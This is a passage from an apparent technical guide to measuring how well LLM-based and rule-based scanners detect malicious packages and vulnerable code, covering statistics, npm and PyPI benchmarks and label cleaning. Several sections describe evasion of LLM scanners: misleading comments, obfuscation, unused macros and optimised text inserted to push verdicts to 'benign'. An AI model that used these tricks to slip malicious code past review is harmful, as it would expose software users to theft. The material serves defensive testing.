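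A company that scans only the packages it uses can afford a looser setting. The same team ran the detector at the 10% setting on 1,596 releases of packages used by a large software company. It raised 46 false alarms, a little over one a day. That is a false-positive rate of 2.9%, not 10%, because the company's packages were different from the general run of PyPI releases. A vendor's advertised false-positive rate may not carry over to a customer's code either, so customers should measure it on their own. (No attack hit any of these packages during the study, so this part says nothing about recall.)

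### Comparing recall at the same false-positive rate

Suppose a vendor responds to the invented test by lowering the scanner's threshold. Recall under evasion rises from 63% to 80%, and the vendor announces a more robust product. If the false-positive rate has also risen from 2% to 10%, precision has dropped to about 0.8%. The scanner now flags more disguised malware and more harmless code, but it may be no better at telling them apart.

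Sun and colleagues' results on undisguised code show that recall alone can be misleading. CodeAstra, a small model specialised in finding vulnerabilities, flagged 69.1% of 5,000 vulnerable functions but also 70% of 500 harmless ones, so its verdicts gave essentially no information about whether a function was vulnerable. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the lowest recall of the six models tested, at 22.4%, but it flagged only 11% of the harmless functions, so its flags were much better evidence of a flaw than CodeAstra's.

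To compare scanners fairly, testers first run each one on harmless samples and find the threshold that gives the chosen false-positive rate, such as 1%. They then use that fixed threshold for both the clean and the evasive copies. It's best to check the false-positive rate on a second, held-out set of harmless samples. Both sets have to be large for very low rates, because a rate of 0.1% on 1,000 harmless samples is a single false alarm.

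Setting a threshold that gives exactly a 1% false-positive rate can be difficult with LLM-based scanners. If the model gives round scores and hundreds of harmless files all get 0.7, no threshold will produce exactly 1%. Some scanners return only a label and have no threshold to adjust, so testers can report their recall and false-positive rate as a pair. A scanner with higher recall and an equal or lower false-positive rate is clearly better than the other. If both its rates are higher, the pair alone doesn't settle which scanner is better.

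Montaruli and colleagues compared their detectors at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%. They disguised malicious packages with obfuscating edits, using software to search for the combination that most lowered each detector's score. The best ordinary detector's recall fell from 95.27% to 24.30%. After they retrained it with some disguised packages included and ran a new attack against it, it caught 95.64% of undisguised malicious packages and 86.81% of disguised ones. Because the false-positive rate was fixed, the improvement can't have come from flagging more packages indiscriminately.

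The gain was much smaller on real packages. In a separate set of PyPI releases collected over 80 days, the original detector found 242 of the 354 malicious releases and the retrained one found 246. Each raised 1,210 false alarms. Real attackers apparently made little use of those disguises at the time, but that could change if many registries adopted such a detector.

### Testing whether evasion changed the verdicts

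Some verdicts change between two runs even if the edit has no effect. McNemar's test checks whether the changes go in one direction more often than chance would explain. It uses only the *b* samples that the scanner detected before the edit but not after, and the *c* samples that it detected only after. Samples with the same verdict both times are left out because they don't show which copy is harder to detect.

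If the edit made no difference, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often *n* = *b* + *c* fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the verdicts did. Where *m* is the smaller of *b* and *c*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*,

*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2^*n*.

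If *b* and *c* are equal, *p* is 1. With ten samples lost and none gained, *p* is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With five lost and none gained, it's 2/32, or 0.0625, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With six lost and none gained, it's 0.031. A tester therefore needs at least six changes in one direction to get a significant result, however many samples are in the test. The invented test's split of 57 to 3 gives a *p* of about 6 × 10^−14, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

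Pairing the verdicts makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose recall falls from 180 out of 200 to 174, with six samples lost and none gained. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.031, while a test that treated the two sets of verdicts as independent would give about 0.35. If the same fall came from 20 losses and 14 gains, McNemar's test would give 0.39, because changes in both directions are more consistent with chance. Testers should therefore publish both counts, *b* and *c*, along with the two recall figures. They should run the test on the neutral and evasive copies to isolate the effect of a comment's claim.

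A non-significant result doesn't show that a scanner is robust. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, used McNemar's test on 100 vulnerable samples with and without misleading comments, and argues that the experiment was large enough to detect a five-point drop in recall. This seems too optimistic. If an attack has a 5% chance of getting each of 100 flagged samples past the scanner, it causes five misses on average, but significance requires at least six. The chance of six or more is only about 38%, even if no sample changes in the other direction. For a ten-point drop, it's about 94%.

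The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that at the 5% significance level, it gave false positives less than 4% of the time in every situation they examined. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. Its false positive rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 of their scenarios. A five-to-none split has a mid-*p* of 0.031, so the choice of version can decide whether a result counts as significant, and testers should make that choice before they see the data.

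Testers who try many attacks also need a stricter significance threshold, since one attack may look effective by luck. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With five attacks the threshold is 1%, and the exact test needs at least eight changes, all in the same direction, to reach it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns that Bonferroni can be too conservative when the comparisons use the same samples, as they normally do here.

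### Confidence intervals and zero errors

McNemar's test shows whether an effect is likely to be real, but testers need confidence intervals to estimate how large it is. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests.

The usual textbook formula takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that it gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. With 100 samples, its supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It fails completely when a scanner gets everything right or everything wrong, because the interval then has zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *r* on *n* samples, with *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

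[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

In the invented test, it gives ranges of 85.1% to 93.4% for clean recall, 56.1% to 69.4% for recall under evasion, and 25.3% to 38.8% for the conditional attack success rate. A second scanner with a conditional rate of 28% wouldn't be clearly better than this one.

When a test finds no errors in *n* samples, the rule of three puts the true error rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A scanner with no false alarms on 300 harmless packages could still have a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean 200 false alarms a week at PyPI's volume. To support a claim that a scanner meets the maintainers' target of 0.001%, a tester would need to run it on about 300,000 harmless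 packages without a false alarm.

All these calculations assume that the samples are independent, and malware samples often aren't. Montaruli and colleagues grouped the malicious packages their detector had found by shared code and identified 22 campaigns. If one disguise works on a package, it will probably work on its near-copies too, so 92 packages may contain little more information than 22 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouped samples was also unreliable on small tests, and suggested a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

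### Repeated runs

A language model's inconsistency between runs can look like successful evasion. Suppose the invented scanner always flags 160 of the 200 samples and flags each of the other 40 half the time. On the first run it flags about 180. If the tester runs the same files again, the scanner will pass about 10 of those 180, giving a conditional attack success rate of 5.6% even though the files haven't changed.

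This problem affects union success even more. After five attacks that had no effect, about 19 of the 20 undecided samples flagged on the first run would have passed at least once, giving a union success rate of nearly 11%. Testers can measure this background rate by running the unchanged copy as many times as they run the attacks. An attacker could still exploit these passes, but they come from the scanner's inconsistency rather than the disguise.

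Thornton's results may include some of this noise. With misleading comments added, Llama 3.3 70B missed 12 samples it had previously detected and detected 11 it had previously missed, so 23 verdicts changed but recall fell by only one point. Thornton ran each version once, reasoning that leading models give nearly the same verdicts every time at the low-randomness setting used. Without a second run of the unchanged files, we can't tell whether the comments pushed Llama's verdicts in both directions or whether the verdicts would have changed anyway.

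Five runs of each copy produce 1,000 verdicts but still cover only 200 samples. The repeated runs show how consistent the scanner is on those samples but add no information about other malware, so an interval calculated from 1,000 verdicts would be too narrow. It's better to calculate the share of runs in which the scanner flagged each sample, then average those shares across samples. Arawjo also recommends reporting how much the results vary for each sample, because an average can hide disagreement between runs.

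The attack can add more randomness to the results than the scanner does. Sun and colleagues found that changing GPT-4o's randomness setting moved the attack success rate by only 1.8 points. They also developed one software-optimised attack on three different sets of practice samples and ran it against a smaller Llama model. Its success rate averaged 31.1%, give or take 11.3 points. A single run of an optimised attack therefore gives only a rough estimate of its success rate, even if the scanner is consistent.

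### Deciding whether an answer is correct

So far, a sample has counted as detected if the scanner flagged it. This is the right measure for an automatic gate, which blocks a flagged package whatever the scanner's reason. The easiest way to record detection is to require the model to return a fixed label, such as "malicious" or "benign", that a program can read. Sun and colleagues got a readable label more than 99.9% of the time. They count evasion only when the label is "benign", so a refusal counts as resistance, which is appropriate only for a scanner that fails closed.

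But a scanner can flag the right file for the wrong reason. In the date-formatting package, it might miss the stolen login token and flag an outdated function instead. A reviewer may then check the function, find it harmless and approve the package. Thornton cites *VulDetectBench*, a test of 17 models, in which accuracy was above 80% at identifying vulnerabilities but below 30% on detailed analysis.

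The scanner's reason for flagging a sample matters more under evasion, because the scanner may flag a scrambled file just for being scrambled. It makes sense to report two recall figures, one for samples flagged and one for samples flagged with an explanation that identifies the actual harm.

The second figure requires someone or something to grade the explanations. Thornton used keywords, counting an answer as a detection if it contained any term from a list for that vulnerability. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but it can miss unusual wording and can credit an answer that mentions a flaw only to dismiss it. An audit of 74 answers found that one of 11 answers with no keyword was a missed paraphrase. In one of 14 answers about files with the more elaborate misleading comments, the model had merely echoed the comment.

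Thornton argues that any such bias cancels out because the same keywords apply to both versions of a file. That holds for paraphrases but probably not for echoes, because a misleading comment may name the flaw it denies, while the version with no comments has nothing to echo. Keyword grading could therefore make misleading comments look less effective than they are. Fourteen answers are also too few to rule out a serious problem. Thornton's interval for the echo rate is 0% to 20.7%, but the rate can't be zero because one echo was found. The Wilson interval is 1.3% to 31.5%.

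Another language model can grade the explanations even when their wording varies, but it also makes mistakes. Arawjo found that running significance tests directly on such a judge's scores produces too many false findings. High agreement with human graders doesn't prevent this, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A judge can agree with people on nearly every answer and still score one group of answers slightly more generously. In a large enough sample, that small bias will appear as a statistically significant difference.

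Arawjo has people grade a random subset and uses their grades to correct the judge's acceptance rate. Suppose a judge accepts 105 of the 126 explanations from the invented test's evasive copies, or 83%. People grade 40 of the 126 and accept 28, where the judge had accepted 34. The judge's rate is too high by 6 in 40, or 15 points, so the corrected estimate is 68%, or about 86 explanations. Recall under evasion would then be 63% if every correct flag counts, but only about 43% if the explanation must also be correct. The final interval has to include the correction's own uncertainty, and Arawjo's software does not make the correction with fewer than 15 human grades.

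In a test of evasion, people should grade scanner answers about both clean and evasive copies, because the judge's errors may differ between the two. The judge may read a scanner's explanation that repeats the attacker's claims, and if it also sees the code, the disguise could fool it directly. A correction based only on clean copies would miss any such difference.

Human audit is the most trustworthy method and the slowest. In *MalGuard* (2025), a study of a PyPI malware detector, two of the researchers separately reviewed every package the detector flagged, and an outside security expert then gave a second review. Of the 144 flagged packages, 113 were malicious, a well-supported precision of 78%. The other 31 were 25 test demos, which used suspicious functions harmlessly, and 6 pranks. The detector had scanned 64,348 packages, but the reviewers checked only the ones it flagged. This kind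 of audit can't measure recall because it misses any malware that evaded the detector.

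## Benchmarks built from real malicious packages

Testers can get realistic samples by collecting malware that attackers have already published. The npm study that compared SocketAI with IntelGuard tested 11 detectors this way, on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages. Guo, Liu and colleagues' *Understanding NPM Malicious Package Detection* (2026), an earlier version of that study, covers eight detectors and breaks down their results by disguise, publication date and combination of tools.

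Every malicious sample in these benchmarks comes from a real attack that someone detected, so the best-hidden malware is probably missing.

### Cleaning up the labels

The team started with 9,551 malicious package versions. Just over half came from five existing datasets, and the other 4,547 were listed in public security databases. npm deletes malware once someone reports it, so the team recovered the code from mirrors, which are copies of the registry that other organisations keep.

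Cleaning removed almost a third of the versions:

- 262 had the same name and version as another entry.
- 1,502 contained no malware, because npm replaces a deleted package with a harmless placeholder and someone had collected the placeholder.
- 1,367 had the wrong label, in the judgement of three experts with PhDs in software supply chain security. A package stayed in only if at least two of them considered it malicious.

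The labels were wrong for 17.6% of the packages the experts reviewed. If the team had kept those labels, a perfect scanner would have appeared to miss more than one in six malicious packages.

The experts probably made some mistakes too. All three agreed on 97.4% of the packages, but the review took about 287 expert-hours, or roughly 44 seconds per package for each expert. That may be enough time for a package that looks just like the previous ten, but it's less likely to be enough for well-hidden malware. Any malware the experts failed to recognise would have been removed from the benchmark as a supposed label error, making the test easier.

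Detection tools also influenced which packages were included. Datadog supplied 935 of the original versions, which its own detection rules had identified. In the earlier version of the study, GuardDog, Datadog's free rule-based scanner, had the best balance of precision and recall, catching 89.92% of the malware with 179 false alarms. That result is partly circular, because Datadog's rules had already identified some of the malware.

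The team chose packages with many downloads as the harmless samples. Earlier research had found that popular packages set off more false alarms than random ones, so they make a harder test. They're also less likely to contain undiscovered malware, and they resemble what companies actually install. However, a language model has probably seen many of them in training and may simply recognise them. Popular packages also tend to be much bigger than malware, so a detector could do fairly well by classifying packages by size.

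*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) used harmless packages of at most 260 lines, because its malicious ones had a median length of only 36 lines. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) used 2,500 harmless packages drawn at random from new releases on PyPI, which is closer to what a registry would scan.

### One model, two very different scanners

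With the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, SocketAI had a recall of 44.41% and IntelGuard 93.82%. SocketAI's cautious scores and self-critical second round explain part of the gap. SocketAI also reads at most 20 files per package and assesses each one separately. If a package's settings file starts one script and that script loads another, each file may look harmless on its own.

IntelGuard takes a different approach, which Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*:

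1. It finds each call to a sensitive function, such as one that opens a network connection, runs a command or reads a file.
2. It traces backwards from the call, across files if necessary, to collect the lines that supply its data or determine whether it runs. In our date-formatting package, this slice would include the lines that read the login token and send it away, but not the code that formats dates.
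3. The model writes a short description of what the slice does.
4. IntelGuard searches a knowledge base of 4,420 entries, which the team extracted from security companies' reports on real malware. It ranks the entries by the average of two similarity scores, one for the code and one for the description.
5. The model reads the slice alongside the closest entries, including the experts' reasons for calling them malicious, and gives a verdict. One malicious slice is enough to flag the package.

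The IntelGuard team credits the retrieved expert knowledge for much of this performance, but its own results suggest that the knowledge base explains little of the gap with SocketAI. On a separate set of 1,028 malicious npm packages, IntelGuard missed 24. A language model without the knowledge base missed 44, and SocketAI missed 580. So a fairly plain set-up caught about 96% of the malware, which suggests that SocketAI's procedure was suppressing detections that a model would otherwise have made. The knowledge base made a bigger difference to false alarms, which fell from 2.3% of harmless packages to 0.2%. (This isn't a clean comparison, because the models that the team names in its tests without the knowledge base are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, not GPT-4.1 mini.)

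The 44.41% may also reflect flaws in the rebuilt SocketAI more than the performance of the original. Guo and colleagues rebuilt it for the IntelGuard paper too, using GPT-4.1 mini for some steps and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano for others. That version caught 87.1% of malicious Python packages but only 43.58% of malicious npm packages, which is odd for a tool designed for npm. They attribute the gap to the model handling Python tricks better than JavaScript ones, and to JavaScript attacks more often spanning several files. An error in the rebuild could also cause the gap, and running the original code would help to test this.

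### What the scanner may already have seen

Five of IntelGuard's eight authors, including its first author, also worked on the npm study. The team that compared the two scanners had therefore built one and rebuilt the other. This overlap doesn't make the result wrong, but a replication by an unconnected team would be very useful.

The IntelGuard team built the tool's knowledge base from web reports about malicious packages listed in OSV, a public database of security problems in open-source software. The npm study also used OSV to find malicious packages for its benchmark, so IntelGuard may have been able to look up an expert's explanation of some of the attacks it was judging. The IntelGuard team excluded such packages from its own tests, but the npm study doesn't report a similar check.

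This overlap probably isn't the main reason for IntelGuard's high score. On its own npm test, with the overlapping packages removed, it caught 97.67% of the malware, more than it caught on the benchmark. But removing a package doesn't remove its near-copies, and attackers often publish the same malicious code under dozens of names. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues extracted the malicious code from 8,543 Python packages and found only 2,283 distinct pieces. The npm benchmark has the same problem, since its cleaning removed only entries with identical names and versions. The team later extracted 17,285 passages of suspicious code from the malicious packages, and only 5,699 were distinct.

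Near-copies can distort a score even if the scanner has no knowledge base. Suppose 60 of 100 malicious packages come from one campaign and the other 40 are unrelated. A scanner that catches the whole campaign and 10 of the others has a recall of 70%, but it has recognised only 11 of 41 attacks, or 27%. Testers can group packages by shared code and report recall both per package and per group. They should also avoid splitting a group between the development and test sets, because the scanner's designers would then be tuning it on near-copies of the test packages.

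Contamination can also come from the language model's training data, which may include the malware or articles about it. The IntelGuard paper tests for this with 959 malicious Python packages published after January 2025. GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended in June 2024, so it couldn't have memorised them. IntelGuard caught 98.75%, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the model remembering specific packages. But a new package can contain old malware, and the paper doesn't give a date for the newest report in the knowledge base.

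Toda and Mori built a scanner in which several AI agents divide up the analysis of a Python package. It caught 98.4% of 500 malicious packages on the first attempt, and the other eight ran out of time. It raised two false alarms among the 2,475 harmless packages that it finished analysing. However, the malware came from a public collection, and the agents could look up information that they hadn't memorised by searching the web and querying VirusTotal, a service that gathers security companies' verdicts on files and web addresses. In the paper's detailed example, an agent learned that seven companies had already flagged an address in the package. Checking addresses is sensible in practice, but it won't help against an attacker who uses a new one. Toda and Mori leave adversarial testing to future work.

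### Most of the malware wasn't hiding

Only 19.7% of the malicious packages in the npm benchmark used evasion, so a scanner that missed all of them and caught the rest would still have a recall of 80.3%. High recall on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a scanner would catch packages from a determined attacker.

Guo and colleagues think most attackers didn't bother to disguise their code because npm had no mandatory scanning before publication, so simple attacks worked. npm introduced mandatory scanning in July 2026, giving attackers more reason to hide what their code does. Over 95% of the packages with known dates were from 2021 to 2025, so the benchmark mostly contains attacks from before that change.

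The 80.3% figure would also have been very different under a broader definition of evasion. Installation scripts carried out the attack in 4,636 packages (72%), but the team classed only 352 packages as abusing those scripts to avoid detection.

Among the packages that did use evasion, results varied enormously between detectors:

| Kind of evasion | Packages | Strong result | Weak result |
|---|---|---|---|
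| Scrambled text strings | 541 | Packj, 86% | SAP and Cerebro, about 26% |
| Abuse of installation scripts | 352 | GuardDog, 86% | GENIE, about 15% |
| Resistance to analysis | 42 | Packj, 100% | SAP and Cerebro, 5% |
| Deletion of traces | 31 | GuardDog, 97% | GENIE and SAP, below 16% |

None of these detectors is LLM-based. SAP and Cerebro use machine learning, and Packj was run in its static mode. The SAP figures are for two of its three variants, except in the last row. Scrambling helps malware evade SAP because it changes the text and file statistics that SAP relies on heavily. GENIE does badly on the abuse of installation scripts because it has no rules to detect this.

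Packj's recall on scrambled malware is 86%, well below its 98.69% recall on all the malware, though the team describes it as unaffected by scrambling. It also flags most harmless packages, so its alarm on a scrambled package is almost no evidence that the package is malicious.

These comparisons can't show how much any disguise lowers detection, because the disguised and undisguised packages are different malware. Packages that resist analysis may be hard to detect for some other reason, such as having more skilled authors. The same caution applies to the finding that disguises can make malware easier to detect. Fewer detectors caught packages with two or three evasion techniques than packages with one, but packages with four or more were the easiest to catch. The team's explanation, that heavily scrambled code is strange enough to look suspicious, seems plausible.

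### How scores changed over time

One SAP variant caught 87.15% of the malware from 2021 but only 39.49% of the malware from 2023. Cerebro's detection rate fell from 76.61% for 2022 to 27.04% for 2024–25, and GENIE's ranged from 3.79% to 72.17%, depending on the period. Packj flags almost everything, so its rate stayed above 97% throughout.

The malware had become simpler: the average package made 12.52 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 and 6.82 in 2023. More packages ran a single command instead of collecting many details about a computer and sending them off. This left statistical detectors with less to detect and made the malware look more like ordinary code.

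The share of packages in the benchmark that use evasion fell from at least 38% in 2020 to 22% in 2024–25. The number rose from 94 to 358, which Guo and colleagues present as a 3.8-fold increase, but the benchmark has far more packages from the later period.

GuardDog's detection rate recovered to 91.42% in 2024–25. The team credits updates to GuardDog's rules, but it used one fixed configuration of each tool for every period, so the recovery must come from a change in the malware. GuardDog's developers may also have written some of those rules after seeing malware that later entered the benchmark, which would be contamination even though no language model is involved. The fairest test uses only malware that appeared after a scanner's rules were written or, for a language model, after its training data ended.

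### Combining scanners

SocketAI had the lowest recall in the earlier version of the npm study, yet it was the most useful partner for GuardDog. The counts below follow from the study's percentages:

| What triggers an alarm | Malicious packages flagged (of 6,420) | Harmless packages flagged (of 7,288) |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog alone | 5,773 | 179 |
| SocketAI alone | 2,851 | 52 |
| Either GuardDog or SocketAI | 6,108 | 225 |
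| Both GuardDog and Packj | 5,718 | 153 |

SocketAI caught 335 of the 647 malicious packages that GuardDog missed and added only 46 false alarms. It apparently detects malicious code that GuardDog's rules don't cover. For a company that already has a rule-based scanner, the useful measure is therefore how many of that scanner's misses a language model would catch, which the model's overall recall doesn't show. Running time also matters, since SocketAI took 146 seconds per package and GuardDog took 2.55.

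Adding a scanner can also make results worse. If an alarm from either GuardDog or Packj were enough to flag a package, Packj could add at most 647 detections, but it would also add more than 6,000 false alarms, lowering precision from 97% to about 50%. Guo and colleagues recommend requiring both tools to agree when a build pipeline must keep false alarms low, but this avoids only 26 of GuardDog's false alarms and loses 55 of its detections.

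The team tried many pairs of scanners and reported the best ones on the same packages it used to choose them, so their scores are probably slightly too high. More importantly, most of the malware wasn't written to evade detection, so the benchmark doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker who knows about both scanners to evade both.

### Harmless code that looks suspicious

Harmless developers obfuscate code too, for example to protect commercial software. A test therefore needs obfuscated harmless packages as well as obfuscated malware.

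The IntelGuard team used both, running an obfuscation tool on malicious and harmless Python packages. The tool renamed variables, encoded text and rearranged the order in which the code runs. The false-positive rates here follow from the precision and recall that Guo and colleagues report:

| Scanner | Recall, ordinary code | Recall, obfuscated code | False positives, ordinary code | False positives, obfuscated code |
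|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | 98.5% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| SocketAI (rebuilt) | 87.1% | 87.4% | 6.5% | 19.2% |
| GuardDog | 82.2% | 78.8% | 7.6% | 2.4% |

The team emphasises that obfuscation lowered IntelGuard's accuracy by only 2.5 points, from 99% to 96.5%, but it also raised the false-positive rate more than eightfold. SocketAI's false-positive rate roughly tripled while its recall barely changed, so measuring recall alone would miss the effect of obfuscation on SocketAI.

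Language models without IntelGuard's knowledge base did much worse. GPT-4o flagged 62.12% of the harmless obfuscated packages, apparently because it treated obfuscation as a sign of malice. GPT-4o mini had done well on ordinary code but missed about 85% of the malicious obfuscated packages, apparently because the obfuscation hid what they did. Both models are fairly old, so newer ones may handle this obfuscation tool's output better.

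Guo and colleagues report 98.28% accuracy on obfuscated code for PyGuard, a related scanner that also retrieves knowledge about past malware. Neither this result nor IntelGuard's measures how the scanners would perform against an adaptive attacker. The IntelGuard test applied one standard tool to every package. Its ordinary and obfuscated sets also differ in size, so they don't contain exactly the same packages, and the published figures don't give a conditional attack success rate.

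### Naming what makes a package malicious

A correct verdict is less useful if the scanner can't explain it. Ryan and colleagues tested 13 language models on 370 malicious Python packages in which people had labelled the harmful lines. The models had to identify which of 47 malicious indicators each package had, such as data theft or a name that imitates a popular package's.

On average, the models found 41% of the indicators (recall), and 70% of the ones they named were correct (precision). The weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.48. It was 0.69 when the models only had to name the right general category out of seven. Only 135 of 50,892 answers listed exactly the right indicators, which is a very strict standard because a package often had eight or nine. About 92% included at least one correct indicator.

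Some misses were unavoidable. A model can't detect that a name imitates a popular package without information about which packages are popular, and the code doesn't include the author's history. The false alarms are more worrying. Models often reported a hidden download or an attack during installation because the code contained an ordinary download or setup function. The team concludes that the models were matching familiar patterns without following what the program did. If so, an attacker might evade them by avoiding the familiar functions.

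The labels were sometimes wrong here too. The label for one package named a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but that code was commented out, so it would never run. A small model, Qwen-3-4B, instead identified a command that did run. The scoring counted its answer as completely wrong, although Ryan and colleagues consider it more accurate than the label.

The same study tested whether models could tell malicious packages from harmless ones. The models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, and most errors were false alarms. The full dataset had 4,070 packages, but the team used only 10 malicious and 93 harmless files here to save money. Even a model that caught all 10 malicious files could have a true recall as low as 72%, by the Wilson interval, so the ranking of the models is very uncertain. The average score across models was 0.74 when the prompt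 contained no examples and 0.23 when it contained a few.

### Malicious updates

Attackers sometimes take over a trusted package and add malware in an update instead of publishing a new package. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues gave language models only the code that had changed since the previous version. Their tool also removed repeated code and unnecessary formatting. This made the input 95.4% smaller on average than the whole package, so over 98.5% of the updates fitted within the models' input limits.

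The best model caught all 209 malicious samples and flagged 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates, a false-positive rate of 0.4%. That is very good for this task, since the best earlier method had a rate of around 5%. But npm receives about 15 updates a minute, so the model would still raise roughly 86 false alarms a day.

The evidence for perfect recall is limited, because only 46 of the 209 samples were real malicious updates. The other 163 were copies of well-known packages with malware added, which the team used as stand-ins for updates. All 163 used the same general type of attack, and none was obfuscated. With no misses among the 46 real updates, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6.5% by the rule of three. It could be even higher because the 46 updates may not be independent, since 33 of them stole information that people typed into web forms.

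Half of the 46 real malicious updates were obfuscated, and the model detected them all. However, when Wyss and colleagues designed mild obfuscations specifically to confuse language models, they found some that would let an adaptive attacker evade detection, a weakness that the test on past attacks had not revealed.

Several of the past attacks were also famous, so the models' training data may have included accounts of them. The team cites a recommendation to rewrite test samples without changing what the code does. If a scanner catches the original but misses the rewritten copy, it may have been relying on memorized examples or superficial features of the code.

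## Testing with code edits that leave behaviour unchanged

Unlike collections of real malware, behaviour-preserving edits let a tester measure how much a disguise lowers detection, because the tester can compare the same program with and without the disguise.

Most of the published experiments edit vulnerable C and C++ functions, so they are only partial evidence about malware.

### What the edits change

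Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 of these edits in 28 publications. Most edits belong to one of five families. The first four are easy to picture in the date-formatting package that steals a login token:

- **Names:** the variable that holds the stolen token gets a different name.
- **Comments:** someone adds, removes or rewrites notes that the computer ignores.
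- **Inactive code:** the file gains lines that never run, such as a branch whose condition is always false.
- **Program structure:** the lines that send the token move into a separate function or file.
- **Compiler-level form:** in a compiled language such as C, a tool rewrites the lower-level instructions that the compiler produces from the source.

Of the 28 publications, 25 renamed variables. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) justifies starting with renaming and inactive code on the practical grounds that a tool can apply both without analysing the program. To reorder two statements safely, the tool has to work out whether one depends on the other. But convenience for testers is not a good guide to what attackers will do, because someone with a single package to hide can restructure it by hand.

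The edited code should also look normal, since a scanner might flag a variable name just because it is unusual. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) describes 11 edits and a check that they didn't make the code less natural, as measured by how predictable its text was.

### Checking that the sample is still valid

Published edits don't always preserve behaviour. Hort and colleagues implemented 39 edits from four publications and manually checked up to 20 functions changed by each edit. Of the 39 edits, 23 changed what the code did.

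Four checks can catch such mistakes, and each has gaps:

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The file follows the language's grammar | A variable renamed in one place but not another |
| Compiling | The names and types fit together | Two lines in the wrong order |
| Running the program's tests | The tested features still work | Changes to anything the tests don't cover |
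| Triggering the harm | The theft or exploit still works | Damage to the rest of the program |

Testers need both of the last two. The date package's own tests would check that it formats dates correctly, but they wouldn't cover the theft, because attackers don't publish tests for it.

Sun and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind and relied on the first two checks. Functions taken out of their projects often don't compile, so the team used a parser to check that each edit introduced no syntax errors. Over 99% of the edited functions passed. The team then ran a compiler's checks on 1,434 functions that compiled before the edits. Every function with an added comment or inactive code still compiled, as did 90.9% of those with a renamed variable. Most of the other 131 had name clashes with standard libraries, and the team counted all 131 as failed attacks.

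Nobody ran the edited code, but this hardly matters for comments and inactive code, which can't normally affect what a C program does. Renaming is riskier. The paper's appendix describes it as a plain text replacement, which could also change a matching word in a message the program prints, and the result would still compile.

Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, went further by rebuilding each edited program, running its tests and confirming that an input known to crash the original still crashed the new version. They also spent 48 hours fuzzing the originals (feeding them automatically generated inputs) and checked that the edited versions gave the same outputs. They acknowledge that even this doesn't guarantee equivalence. For example, malware that acts only on a particular date could stop working without failing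 any of these checks.

### Five edits against six models

Sun and colleagues' benchmark has 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from three public collections. Each model received one function at a time and had to label it vulnerable or benign. The five edits were:

- renaming a variable
- adding a comment
- adding an unused macro (a shorthand that C expands before compiling)
- adding a block that the compiler skips
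- adding a branch that never runs

The team used software to optimise text on a smaller model to push the verdict towards "benign". Every edit included this same text, across all functions and all six models. The team measured false-positive rates on a separate set of 500 harmless functions.

| Model | Clean recall | False-positive rate | Complete resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.04% | 16.8% | 0.32% |
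| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 11.0% | 0.62% |
| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 70.0% | 5.00% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04% | not reported | 12.28% |
| GPT-4o | 46.00% | 36.2% | 13.00% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 54.4% | 55.96% |

For five of the six models, at least 87% of the functions the scanner had originally flagged escaped detection under at least one of the five edits. GPT-5-mini was the exception, with more than half of its detections surviving all five edits.

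StarCoder2's result depends almost entirely on one edit. The unused macro succeeded 86.83% of the time, and none of the other four edits succeeded more than 4% of the time. Without the macro, StarCoder2's complete resistance would have been at least 92.9%, the best of the six.

The scores also depend on where the inserted text goes. Moving a comment within the same function changed its success rate against Llama from 23% to 75%. Sun and colleagues calculated complete resistance using only one position per edit.

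For GPT-5-mini, the single-edit success rates ranged from 10.62% to 28.14%. If the edits succeeded independently of each other, the share of detections that survived all five would be

0.8938 × 0.8166 × 0.7186 × 0.7843 × 0.8242 ≈ 0.34,

and at least one edit would succeed on about 66%. The measured figure is 44.04%, so the same samples fail repeatedly. A function that got past GPT-5-mini at all did so under 2.2 of the five edits on average, compared with about 1.5 if the edits were independent.

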